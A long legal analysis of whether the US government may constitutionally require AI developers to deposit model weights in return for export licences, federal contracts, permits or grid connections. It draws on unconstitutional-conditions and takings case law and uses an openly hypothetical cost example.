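# Requiring AI developers to hand over model weights in return for export licences, contracts, permits or power: the constitutional limits

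## How a licence, contract or permit could be used to obtain model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions of them, and together with the model's code they are enough to run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models secret and sell access instead. Customers send questions over the internet to a model running on servers the company owns or rents, and they receive only the answers.

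The US government could try to order a developer (the company that trained the model and holds its weights) to hand over a copy of the weights. But the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and an outright order would immediately invite a claim for it. A less conspicuous method is to make the copy a condition of something the developer needs, such as permission to ship chips abroad or to build on a wetland. The case law on such conditions, known as the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, limits what the government may demand in return for a benefit that it is free to refuse.

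### What the holder of a copy has

Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. Nearly all the expense lies in training, which produces a set of files that can be copied for almost nothing. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a press account of an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model.

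Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer knowing, retrain it, remove its refusals or study how it works. The developer can no longer monitor use or close an account, as it can with an ordinary customer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes this point about weights that a developer has published. A copy held only by the government is a smaller loss, since competitors still lack it, but the developer has similarly little control over how the government uses it.

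A government with a copy of the weights would still need expensive chips to run it, and perhaps expert help. Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency to help it use the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The copy would also soon be out of date, because developers replace their best models within months. A government that wanted to keep up would have to demand each new model or include future models in its first demand.

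### Why a government might want one

Officials have been most open about testing. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all give the Commerce Department access to models before release, an arrangement The Next Web describes as voluntary and without legal basis. In June 2026 the government was also pressing Meta to share its models for review, as Moon reported in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (2026). Most tests need only access, but a copy of the weights helps with the rest, such as tests that retrain the model to see what it can do without its safeguards, or tests with classified questions that an agency would rather not send to a company's servers.

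The government might also want model weights so that it can keep using AI systems without relying on the developer. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on. He also directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Holding the weights on a government machine would protect continued use better than a contractual clause could. However, the memorandum does not mention weights or define "other means".

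Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, for work that includes research on the ageing of plutonium. This is the closest public example of a government facility running a frontier model on its own hardware. But both the laboratory and OpenAI call it a partnership, and OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* presents the plan as an agreement to help the laboratories' scientists. Neither account links delivery of the model to a licence or a permit.

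Finally, the government may want to keep a model from others. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reports that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Requiring a deposit of the weights is a poor way to restrict access, because the developer keeps its own copy and the deposit creates a second one that a spy could steal. This matters if the government gives secrecy as its reason for the demand, because courts consider how well a demand serves its stated purpose.

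"Deposit" here means handing the government, or a custodian it names, a complete copy of the weights. It can take three forms:

- A **sealed copy** stays closed until a stated event, such as the developer's bankruptcy or its refusal to keep serving the military.
- A **testing copy** is for evaluation only.
- A **usable copy** is one the government may run for its own purposes.

The files might be identical in all three cases, but the government's promise about them differs, and the developer has to rely on the government to keep it.

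### Four kinds of benefit, and who applies for them

The benefits in question fall into four groups. Different bodies control them, and the applicant is often somebody other than the developer.

| Benefit | Who decides | Who usually applies |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for chips | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | The exporter: a chip maker, server maker or cloud company |
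| Federal contract | The agency that is buying | The developer, or a cloud company or contractor that supplies its model |
| Permit or lease for a site | The Army Corps of Engineers for wetlands; for federal land, the agency that manages it | The company building the data center, or a utility that needs a power line |
| Power connection | A utility or grid operator, under state regulators and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | The data center's owner |

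BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, a notice that the company now needs a licence for a stated export. The requirement binds immediately. BIS can therefore create the need for a licence as well as grant one, as it probably did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. The federal government has less leverage over power connections, because it usually has no authority to grant them.

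A chip maker cannot deposit weights it has never held. If BIS told a chip maker that it would license a shipment once the customer, an AI developer, handed over its model weights, the chip maker would stand to lose a sale and the developer its weights. Only the chip maker would have applied for the licence, so a court would have to decide which of them, if either, could challenge the condition.

### What the public record shows

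A limited search of public sources found no federal licence, contract or permit conditional on a deposit of model weights. This is weak evidence about classified contracts and unpublished letters, which could contain such a condition.

The closest text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Congress has not enacted. It would let the Secretary of Energy request the weights, code and training data of any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill is closer to a command than to a bargain, since the developer would get only permission to sell its own product in return.

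Everything else on the record concerns access, information or use. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts that an earlier executive order, issued by President Biden in 2023, made developers report who owned and possessed their weights and how they protected them. The order did not make them hand the weights over. The memorandum also lists conditions on federal funding among the more promising ways to oversee AI without new legislation, so the general idea of offering benefits in return for oversight is not new.

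The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump issued on June 2, invites developers to give the government "access" to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order calls for intellectual-property protection, disclaims any mandatory licensing and does not use the word "weights". The administration has kept the resulting framework private, but sources told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who opened them. Axios does not report whose environments these would be. This is access if the models stay on the developer's premises, but it begins to look like a testing copy if they are held on the government's. The framework leaves out open models, for which a deposit would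 be pointless because the government can already download the published weights.

The government has mostly used contracts to make demands about how it may use AI models. A licence to use a model on the developer's servers does not give the government the weights. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a clause giving agencies an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful purpose during the contract. McGuireWoods, a law firm, notes that contractors would have kept ownership of their base models. GSA retreated from that licence in a June revision, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Pentagon insisted on similar "any lawful use" language, which led to its dispute with Anthropic. Lawfare traces that demand to a January memo.

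The record shows that the government is willing to use leverage. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that a senior defense official threatened to use export controls, among other tools, against uncooperative companies. When Commerce lifted its June controls on Anthropic's models, it cited the company's promises to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity (Cyber Security News, 2026). That list does not include handing over a copy of the weights. Still, the government restricted a product and then eased the restriction in return for promises, and it could use the same method to seek promises of other kinds. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that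 the review framework is voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

### If the government may refuse, why may it not set terms?

Nobody has a constitutional right to a federal contract, so it seems that the government may offer one on whatever terms it likes, and that a developer who declines is no worse off than before. Lawyers describe this as the greater power (to refuse a contract) including the lesser (to grant one with conditions).

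The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926). Frost & Frost, a trucking firm, hauled citrus fruit over California's highways under a single private contract. California would let it use the roads for this business only if it accepted regulation as a common carrier, a business that must serve the public at large. The state could not simply have ordered a private carrier to become a common one. It replied that it was ordering nothing, because it could keep commercial trucks off the public roads and Frost was free not to use them. The majority thought a firm that lived by trucking had no real choice. It also reasoned that if a state could make a firm give up one constitutional right by threatening to withhold a privilege, it could make the firm give up the rest in the same way.

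*Frost* comes from a period when the Court protected businesses from economic regulation far more than it does now, so it would be weak authority by itself. But the Court later applied its principle to other rights. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963) it held that South Carolina could not deny unemployment benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist because she refused to work on Saturdays. *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) then gave the doctrine its standard modern statement. Robert Sindermann taught at a Texas state college on one-year contracts, and the regents declined to renew his contract after he publicly opposed them. The Court held that even though he had no tenure and the regents could have let him go for many other reasons, they could not do so for criticising them. Otherwise the government could use its benefits to obtain indirectly what it had no power to command.

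A government's power to refuse a licence, contract or permit does not include the power to grant one in exchange for model weights, because the conditional offer is a way to acquire rights that a refusal would leave with the developer.

Not all conditions are suspect. The government may require food stamps to be spent on food, an example from PolicyRisk's *Unconstitutional Conditions*, and it may surely buy a copy of a model from a willing seller. PolicyRisk rightly adds that the Supreme Court has never fully rationalized the doctrine. *Perry* was also about speech, whereas a developer's most natural complaint is about property. The Court has developed a separate line of property cases on building permits, including *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), but it is unsettled how far those cases apply beyond land.

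### The four premises of a challenge

A developer that wanted to defeat a demand for its weights would have to establish something like this:

1. The deposit requires it to give up a right that the Constitution protects.
2. The benefit is not a fair exchange for that right, so the developer has not simply made a bargain it could have declined.
3. The condition is not sufficiently related to the benefit.
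4. A court can hear the claim and grant relief.

The developer's argument fails if the government defeats any one of the four premises. Which premise is weakest depends on the benefit. An agency that buys an AI system can plausibly say that a copy of the weights is part of what it is paying for, which casts doubt on the second and third premises. An agency issuing a wetlands permit cannot say this. For export licences, the fourth premise may be the hardest to establish, because the decision involves national security and the applicant may be a chip maker.

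To illustrate these differences, suppose a developer has spent $1 billion training a model whose weights it keeps secret. It wants a licence to send 50,000 chips to its own data center abroad, is bidding for a $200 million federal contract, and needs a wetlands permit and a grid connection for a new 500-megawatt site at home. Officials offer each of these only if the developer deposits the weights.

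The example is more favourable to the developer than real cases would often be, because the developer makes every application itself. The $1 billion is the training cost, and the weights could be worth much more, or much less once a rival releases something better. The contract would bring in a fifth of the training cost, before subtracting the developer's expenses for the work. Whether that is a good price for a copy of the weights depends on which kind of copy the officials want. A sealed copy might cost the developer almost nothing if it stays sealed, but could cost it most of the model's commercial value if it leaks.

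## Whether weights are property and whether a deposit takes them

In *Koontz*, its 2013 building-permit case, the Supreme Court said that a condition can be unconstitutional only if the government could not have imposed the same demand by direct order. The developer's property argument therefore depends first on whether an order to hand over a copy of its weights, with nothing offered in return, would take private property. If it would, making the same demand a condition of a licence, contract or permit asks the developer to give up a right. Otherwise, the property argument fails, and the developer would have to rely on some other right, such as freedom of speech.

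Model weights are almost certainly property. Whether the government would take them by obtaining a copy is a much harder question, because the developer would still have its weights afterwards.

### Weights as trade secrets

LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) describes two requirements for a trade secret. The owner must have kept the information secret, and it must have economic value because competitors do not have it. The weights of a closed frontier model easily meet both, since developers guard them closely and rivals would pay a great deal for them.

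Other kinds of intellectual property are a poor fit for weights. Copyright requires a human author, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, but weights come out of a mathematical training process. Patents cover inventions that an applicant can define precisely, but most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and practical know-how. Even a valid patent might not help against the government. In 2006 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents.

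Trade-secret protection ends when the secrecy ends, so a developer that has published its weights has no secret left for the government to take. Competitors can also reduce a secret's value without learning it. Musser describes distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's behaviour for far less money. The weights stay secret, but they are worth less, and so is any claim for their loss.

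### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto, a Missouri chemical company, had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling them in the United States, and registration required test data. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. Monsanto sued after Congress allowed the EPA to rely on one company's data when a competitor applied to register a similar product, and to publish some of the data.

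The Court held that the data was property to the extent that Missouri law protected it as a trade secret. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in trust, and if the owner goes bankrupt, the secret passes to the bankruptcy trustee. Whether the EPA had taken this property depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

| Data submitted | Rule at the time | Would the EPA's use or publication take it? |
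|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No specific promise about test data; a general criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, punished officials for unauthorised disclosure | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not publish data that qualified as a trade secret, or use it for another applicant without consent | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, then use by competitors, who had to offer payment until the fifteenth year; the EPA could publish much of the safety data | No |

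The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it handed the data over. It had an explicit government guarantee of this only between 1972 and 1978. After 1978 it knew what the EPA might do with the data and submitted it anyway. If a company knows the conditions, and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest, giving up data in return for a registration "can hardly be called a taking". The decision is the government's best authority for any exchange of weights for a licence, but it has no bearing on an order that offers the developer nothing in return.

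Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period because she could not see why the Trade Secrets Act, which carried criminal penalties, gave companies less reason to expect secrecy than a 1972 clause that mostly carried none. Her objection is a good one, but no other justice joined her. The majority also noted that the Act does not stop an agency from using a secret internally. A developer that deposited its weights with no terms attached would therefore have some protection against publication but very little against officials running the model themselves, which means officials are in a safer legal position when they promise less.

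In *Monsanto*, the company objected to what the EPA did with its data, not to the duty to submit it. The Court therefore never had to decide whether the government takes a secret merely by making the owner share it.

The Court also refused to block the EPA's programme, because a company that has lost property under a valid statute can sue for compensation afterwards. Compensation would be little help to a developer that wants to keep its weights rather than be paid for them.

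### Books for the Library of Congress

The D.C. Circuit considered a government demand for copies in *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* (2023). Valancourt is a small press that reprints rare fiction, printing each copy when a customer orders it. Federal law requires copyright owners to deposit copies of published works for the Library of Congress, and in June 2018 the Copyright Office demanded one copy each of 341 Valancourt books.

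Jenkins replied that this would cost more than $2,500, which the press could not afford, and offered to sell the books at cost. The Office dropped some titles that were entirely in the public domain and repeated its demand for the other 240. If Valancourt refused, it faced fines of up to $250 a book ($60,000 altogether) plus the retail price of the books, and another $2,500 if the refusal was wilful or repeated.

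The D.C. Circuit found a straightforward physical taking because the government wanted the books for its own use and the press would lose every right in the copies it handed over. The option of paying a fine instead did not change the result, since otherwise the government could avoid the Fifth Amendment by letting every owner choose between handing over property and paying its price.

The government called the deposit part of an exchange for copyright protection. But an author gets copyright automatically on writing the work down, and keeps it whether or not anyone deposits a copy, so Valancourt would have received nothing new for its books. The court accepted that earlier law was different. From 1790 an author had to deposit a copy to get copyright, and under the 1909 Act an author who ignored a demand for copies could lose the copyright.

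The government's last argument was that Valancourt could have escaped the demand by abandoning its copyrights. No statute, regulation or letter had mentioned this option before the lawsuit, and the only procedure in the Copyright Office's manual involved a $125 fee. In April 2024 the Department of Justice (2024) told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

The press stood to lose little, since it could have gone on printing and selling the same 240 books. The court still found a taking, because the government was acquiring objects that belonged to the press. If weights are like books, the government cannot defend a demand for them by arguing that the developer keeps its own copy.

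It is unsettled whether model weights should be treated like printed books. During the lawsuit over book deposits, the Copyright Office offered to accept electronic copies, and the D.C. Circuit expressly declined to say whether demanding electronic copies would have been constitutional. The trial judge had thought it "not at all clear" how rules developed for land would apply to digital copies. A publisher that sends a file gives the government a copy without giving up its own.

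If officials want the weights delivered on hard drives, as o3 was when OpenAI's representative carried it into Los Alamos in locked briefcases, a developer could base its claim on the hardware. The government acquires an object, so *Valancourt* applies directly. But if the drive is all the government has taken, it owes only the price of a drive. To claim more, the developer has to argue that the government took the information, and no court has settled which test applies to that.

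### Which test applies

The test for physical takings favours the developer most. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) the Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The farmers kept their land and could still farm it, but the Court found a taking, without weighing the rule's harms against its benefits, because the state had appropriated their right to keep people out. The Court distinguished taking property for the government or for others, by whatever means, from restricting what owners may do with their own property.

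*Cedar Point* distinguishes taking property from restricting how its owner uses it, and a deposit falls on the taking side. The developer can still use its weights as it likes, and the government gains a copy it did not have before. The Supreme Court also said in *Monsanto* that the right to exclude others is central to the definition of a trade secret. Together, the two cases make a forced deposit look like an appropriation of that right. But *Cedar Point* was about people walking onto land, and the government will reply that nobody has physically entered or carried off anything.

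A developer could instead argue that the requirement destroys all the economic value of its weights. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is a taking whatever its purpose. This rule would suit a law that made a developer publish its weights, but it is a poor fit for a deposit because the developer can still sell access to the model, and because the Court suggested in *Lucas* that owners of personal property should expect regulation that might make it worthless.

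If neither rule applies, the court applies the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court found no taking when New York stopped the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. Courts consider the economic impact on the owner, the interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action, with no fixed formula for balancing them. Owners seldom win, and courts have often upheld rules that cost owners most of a property's value.

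This uncertainty arose in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), where two judges agreed that a state had taken trade secrets but disagreed about why. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. The companies had spent millions on their formulas. Only a few employees knew any complete recipe, and suppliers shipped ingredients in packages that disguised the contents.

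Judge Torruella applied the *Penn Central* factors and found a taking. Judge Selya thought the factors unnecessary, because publication destroys a trade secret completely. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) wrote of the decision's "disarray". The dispute is partly about whether the property is the secret alone, which disclosure would destroy, or the whole cigarette business, which would still sell plenty of cigarettes. *Monsanto* favours the narrower definition, since the Court there thought it irrelevant that data might remain useful to the company after disclosure.

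One detail in *Philip Morris* helps the government. Texas also required brand-by-brand ingredient lists but did not allow publication of any that were trade secrets, and the tobacco companies complied without ever challenging the law. Their choice not to sue sets no precedent, and they may have had other reasons for it, but it suggests that companies with very valuable secrets did not think a confidential copy in a government office was worth suing over.

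Massachusetts had also argued that a company has no property right in information that the law requires it to disclose. Judge Torruella rejected this argument. A state cannot protect trade secrets in general and then abolish the right for the one company whose secret it wants. Congress would face the same difficulty if it tried to avoid paying compensation by declaring that weights above some size are not property.

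The case for applying the physical-takings rule is strongest when the government gets a usable copy, because it can then run the model, and that ability is what the developer sells. If the copy stays sealed, courts would probably apply *Penn Central* instead, and the developer would probably lose. A copy held for testing falls between the two, depending on how long the government keeps it and what the tests involve.

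### xAI's challenge in California

xAI, the first AI company to bring this sort of claim, had weaker facts than a developer facing a demand for its weights would have. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025 and argued in its motion for a preliminary injunction that the law, as applied to it, violated the First Amendment and the Takings Clause.

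Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March, criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that he accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown how its datasets or methods differed from its competitors'. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

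A developer defending its weights would not have this problem, because it could identify the exact files, show who has access to them and prove that no competitor has the same ones. AB 2013 does not require anyone to disclose weights, so the ruling leaves open what would happen if a law did.

Timing could matter too. LawAI suggests that xAI's claim might be stronger because AB 2013 covers models released before its enactment. LawAI looks at what a company expected when it developed the information, but in a footnote to *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court looked at what the company expected when it submitted the data. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2025 and officials first demand a deposit in 2026. On LawAI's approach, the developer can object that it invested before the rules changed. If expectations are measured at submission, that objection is weaker because the developer knew the terms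 when it handed over the weights.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes the appeal as a First Amendment challenge, so the decision may contain little about takings.

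### What the government would owe

If a court does find a taking, the government owes the market value of what the owner lost, not the training cost in the running example.

The example needs further assumptions, all invented. On the day of the deposit, the developer expects the model to earn $600 million, after running costs, before a newer one replaces it. Of this, $80 million would come from the $200 million federal contract, which costs $120 million to perform. If the weights leaked to the public, rivals could offer the same model and the developer's remaining earnings would fall by three-quarters. The chance of a leak is 2% for a sealed copy and 4% for a copy that officials handle.

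| Copy | Developer's expected loss | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | $9 million | 2% of $450 million |
| Testing | $18 million | 4% of $450 million |
| Usable | About $96 million | $80 million in lost federal earnings, plus 4% of $390 million |
| Any copy that then leaks | Up to $450 million | Three-quarters of $600 million |

If nobody ever opens or steals the sealed copy, the government could apparently have taken property and still owe nothing for it. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court considered a state programme that used the interest on clients' money held by lawyers. The Court was willing to assume that the state had taken the interest, but it held that the compensation due was zero because the clients could not have earned any net interest on their own. The developer's best reply is that compensation depends on value at the time of the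 taking. On that day the risk of a leak was real, and a careful owner would have charged for it, which is the basis for the $9 million.

If officials later open the sealed copy and use it, the developer could bring another claim, but by then newer models might have made that claim worth very little.

If government testers discover that a model helps people make weapons, and customers leave when the finding becomes public, the developer probably cannot recover the lost profits. In *Monsanto* the Court said that when disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects, profits fall because customers value the product less. The owner has not lost its edge over competitors, so the government has not taken a trade secret.

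Giving the government a copy of the weights that it can run seems to take the developer's property, even if competitors learn nothing. The developer makes money from its weights by charging people to use the model, and a customer that can run its own copy for ever gets that use without paying. The government could cite the same passage to argue that a trade secret's value lies in the owner's advantage over competitors, which is unaffected because the government is only a customer. Even if the developer wins this dispute, it cannot simply claim everything the agencies would have paid. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat requisitioned in wartime, the Court excluded from compensation the part of the price that came from the government's own urgent demand.

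If requiring a usable copy is a physical taking, the government owes about $96 million. Under *Penn Central*, a court would compare that loss with the model's expected earnings, and could easily decide that 16% is too little to be a taking. The developer would then have to rely on the character of the government's action, and argue that running somebody else's model is very different from regulating it.

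A leak is the worst outcome for the developer and may be the hardest to get compensation for. The Federal Circuit held in *Ridge Line v. United States* (2003) that a taking must be something the government intended, or the direct, natural or probable result of an activity it authorised. If an agency deliberately gives the weights to a rival contractor after promising secrecy, that looks like a taking under *Monsanto*. If foreign hackers steal them from a badly protected server, the developer probably has a negligence claim, which federal law restricts, or a contract claim if it obtained a written promise of security. A developer would be wise to ask at the start to be paid for this risk.

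### Emergencies, contraband and national security

The government would surely argue that frontier models are dangerous, so the usual rules do not apply. Courts have recognised several exceptions of this kind, but most cover destroying property or restricting its use.

The Supreme Court applied the emergency exception in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), holding that the government owed the owners nothing for oil terminals the Army had demolished in Manila as Japanese forces approached. The government could rely on this case if it wiped a server to stop an enemy from stealing model weights. Taking a copy for its own use would be closer to *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), where officials took over a coal mine during the Second World War to prevent a strike. The Court required compensation in that case even though the country needed the coal.

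The contraband exception goes back to *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Kansas had banned the making of beer, which ruined a brewer's business, and the Court held that a state may prohibit harmful uses of property without paying the owner. This might cover a ban on releasing a dangerous model, but it is hard to see how it covers a deposit, since the developer would still be selling the model to the public with the government's permission, and the government would want a copy because the model is useful.

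Courts have also been reluctant to compensate losses caused by national-security regulation. During the Second World War the government closed gold mines so that their workers would move to more essential mining. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Court found no taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. Commerce's June 2026 order making Anthropic withdraw two models resembles the gold-mine order, since it stopped a company from using its property and gave the government nothing. A demand for the weights would be more like the seizure of the coal mine.

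National security may help the government more indirectly, through the *Penn Central* test. In *Monsanto* the Court thought that a company in an industry with a long history of public concern and regulation should expect the government to change its mind about secrecy. AI does not yet have a long history of regulation, so a developer that trained its model in 2024 could fairly say that it never expected a demand for the weights. A developer that trained its model in 2027, after the export controls and government reviews of 2026, would find that harder to say.

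## When an exchange with the government is voluntary

If the government forces a developer to hand over a copy of its weights that officials can run, it probably takes the developer's property. But the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reasoned in 2025 that every physical taking involves a government mandate, so a company that gives up property in a voluntary exchange has no takings claim. A developer that agreed to hand over a copy of its weights for a licence or a contract would have to explain why that agreement does not defeat its claim.

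A developer that agreed to hand over its weights would naturally say it had no real choice. Courts have accepted this argument from raisin growers and state governments, but rejected it from a drug company that expected to lose more than half its American sales. The size of the loss therefore cannot decide these cases. It seems to matter more whether a company that turns the government down can still do business with everybody else.

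### Offers, threats and baselines

A proposal is a threat rather than an offer if refusing it leaves the person worse off than before. Telling the two apart requires a baseline, which is the position the person would have been in if nobody had made the proposal.

In the running example, the developer would make $80 million on its $200 million federal contract. Suppose the agency wants a usable copy of the weights as part of the deal. The copy carries a 4% risk of a leak that would cost the developer $390 million of its other earnings, an expected loss of about $16 million. If the agency would otherwise have bought nothing, the proposal is an offer, because the developer gains $64 million by agreeing. If the agency would have awarded the contract anyway, the proposal is a threat, even if officials word it identically, because the developer ends up $16 million worse off than it would have been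 if it agrees and $80 million worse off if it refuses.

The baseline for telling an offer from a threat can be what would probably have happened otherwise or what the person had a right to. The philosopher Robert Nozick showed in *Coercion* (1969) that the two can give different answers. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave.

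Courts that review government bargains mostly look at legal rights. This disadvantages a developer that has held federal contracts for years, because past sales do not entitle it to future ones. It is also a problem with licences, because officials can create a new licence requirement and then offer the licence in return for the weights. If a court takes the new requirement as given, the licence looks like a benefit. To protect the developer, the court would have to ask whether the requirement was lawful and whether officials would have imposed it if they had not wanted the weights.

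### Five theories of what is wrong with a conditional benefit

Legal scholars have argued for decades about how to choose the baseline, and some think the search is a mistake. Cass Sunstein, in *Why the Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine Is an Anachronism* (1990), objected that judges who look for coercion tend to treat private property and little government as the natural state, and every public programme as a departure from it. He would drop the general doctrine and ask, for each right, whether the government has a good enough reason to burden it. That test is sensible for speech but less helpful for property, because the Fifth Amendment lets the government take property for almost any public purpose as long as it pays. A developer could therefore accept that an agency has a good reason for wanting its weights and still want to be paid for them.

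Kathleen Sullivan's *Unconstitutional Conditions* (1989) also gives up on defining coercion. Sullivan worried about how conditions affect society as a whole. They shift power from private people to the government, and they leave people who depend on public benefits with fewer rights than people who do not. The same could happen to AI developers. A company rich enough to ignore federal contracts would keep its weights secret, while a smaller rival would hand its own over. But almost every condition shifts some power to the government, and Sullivan reserved the strictest review for the liberties that courts protect most strongly, such as speech and religion. The theory would give less help to a developer with only a property claim.

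Richard Epstein, who is more concerned with property, argued in *Unconstitutional Conditions, State Power, and the Limits of Consent* (1988) that consent is a poor safeguard when the other party is a monopolist. A state that controls all the roads can charge a trucking firm nearly everything its business is worth, and the firm will still agree. The argument fits permits well, since a developer that dislikes the Army Corps of Engineers' terms cannot get a wetlands permit from anyone else. But it depends on some idea of what a fair-minded state would have charged, so it again requires a baseline. It also seems to rule out hard bargaining by any very large government buyer, which courts have been unwilling to do.

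Philip Hamburger argues in *Purchasing Submission* (2021) that consent is mostly irrelevant, because the Constitution limits what the government may do and no private person can expand the government's powers by agreeing to something. If this is right, a developer's agreement could not authorise a search or a restriction on speech that would otherwise be unconstitutional. But the argument can't fully settle the question for property, because the Fifth Amendment restricts takings, not purchases, and people regularly sell land to the government.

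Mitchell Berman, in *Coercion Without Baselines* (2001), suggested looking at what the government would do if its offer were declined, and why. A conditional proposal is coercive if it would be wrong for the government to withhold the benefit, for instance because its purpose would be to punish someone for keeping a constitutional right. An official who rejects a sound wetlands application because the applicant kept its weights is punishing the applicant, but an agency that buys a rival's system because it comes with a copy of the weights is only choosing the product it prefers.

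Berman's test is the most useful of the five for judging a demand for weights, because it focuses on the refusal, which a court can examine. But a punitive refusal is hard to prove, because officials seldom write down that they are punishing someone, and a wetlands application nearly always has some flaw that could justify refusal.

Some threats are wrongful on any theory because the official has no power to carry them out. Huberfeld and Lawrence point out in *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* that such threats can still work, because the executive branch acts first and a court may intervene too late to undo the harm. One of their examples is the Trump administration's threat to cancel law firms' security clearances unless the firms promised free legal services. A developer might likewise deposit its weights to avoid an order that it would eventually have defeated in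 court.

### The raisin growers

The Department of Agriculture used to stabilise raisin prices by keeping part of the crop off the open market. In some years it required growers to set aside a share of their raisins and transfer ownership to the government, which could sell them or give them away. The growers kept a claim to any money left after the programme's expenses. The department demanded 47% of the crop one year and 30% the next, and in one of those years the growers' claim was worth nothing.

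The Horne family refused to set any raisins aside. When the government sent trucks to the family's plant, the Hornes would not let them in, and the department imposed a fine and a civil penalty. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the programme was a physical taking. According to Morrison (2015), the vote was 8 to 1, and three of the eight disagreed with the other five only about the remedy.

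The government argued that nobody forced the Hornes into the raisin business, since they could have planted other crops or sold their grapes for juice or wine. Chief Justice Roberts was not persuaded. He wrote that "Let them sell wine" was probably no more comforting to the growers than similar retorts had been to others in history.

The government also relied on *Monsanto*, in which the Court had treated test data as something a company surrenders in exchange for a pesticide registration. Roberts replied that permission to sell a hazardous chemical is a special benefit, but selling raisins to people in other states is a basic and familiar use of one's own property. Although the government may regulate such sales, it may not treat the freedom to make them as a special benefit and demand 47% of the crop in return.

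*The right to use your property isn't a privilege*, by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for property owners, points to *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), an earlier beach-house case that Roberts cited here. The Court said in *Nollan* that the right to build on one's own land "cannot remotely be described as a 'governmental benefit'", even though an owner may need a permit to exercise it. A permit requirement therefore does not by itself make an ordinary activity a government benefit.

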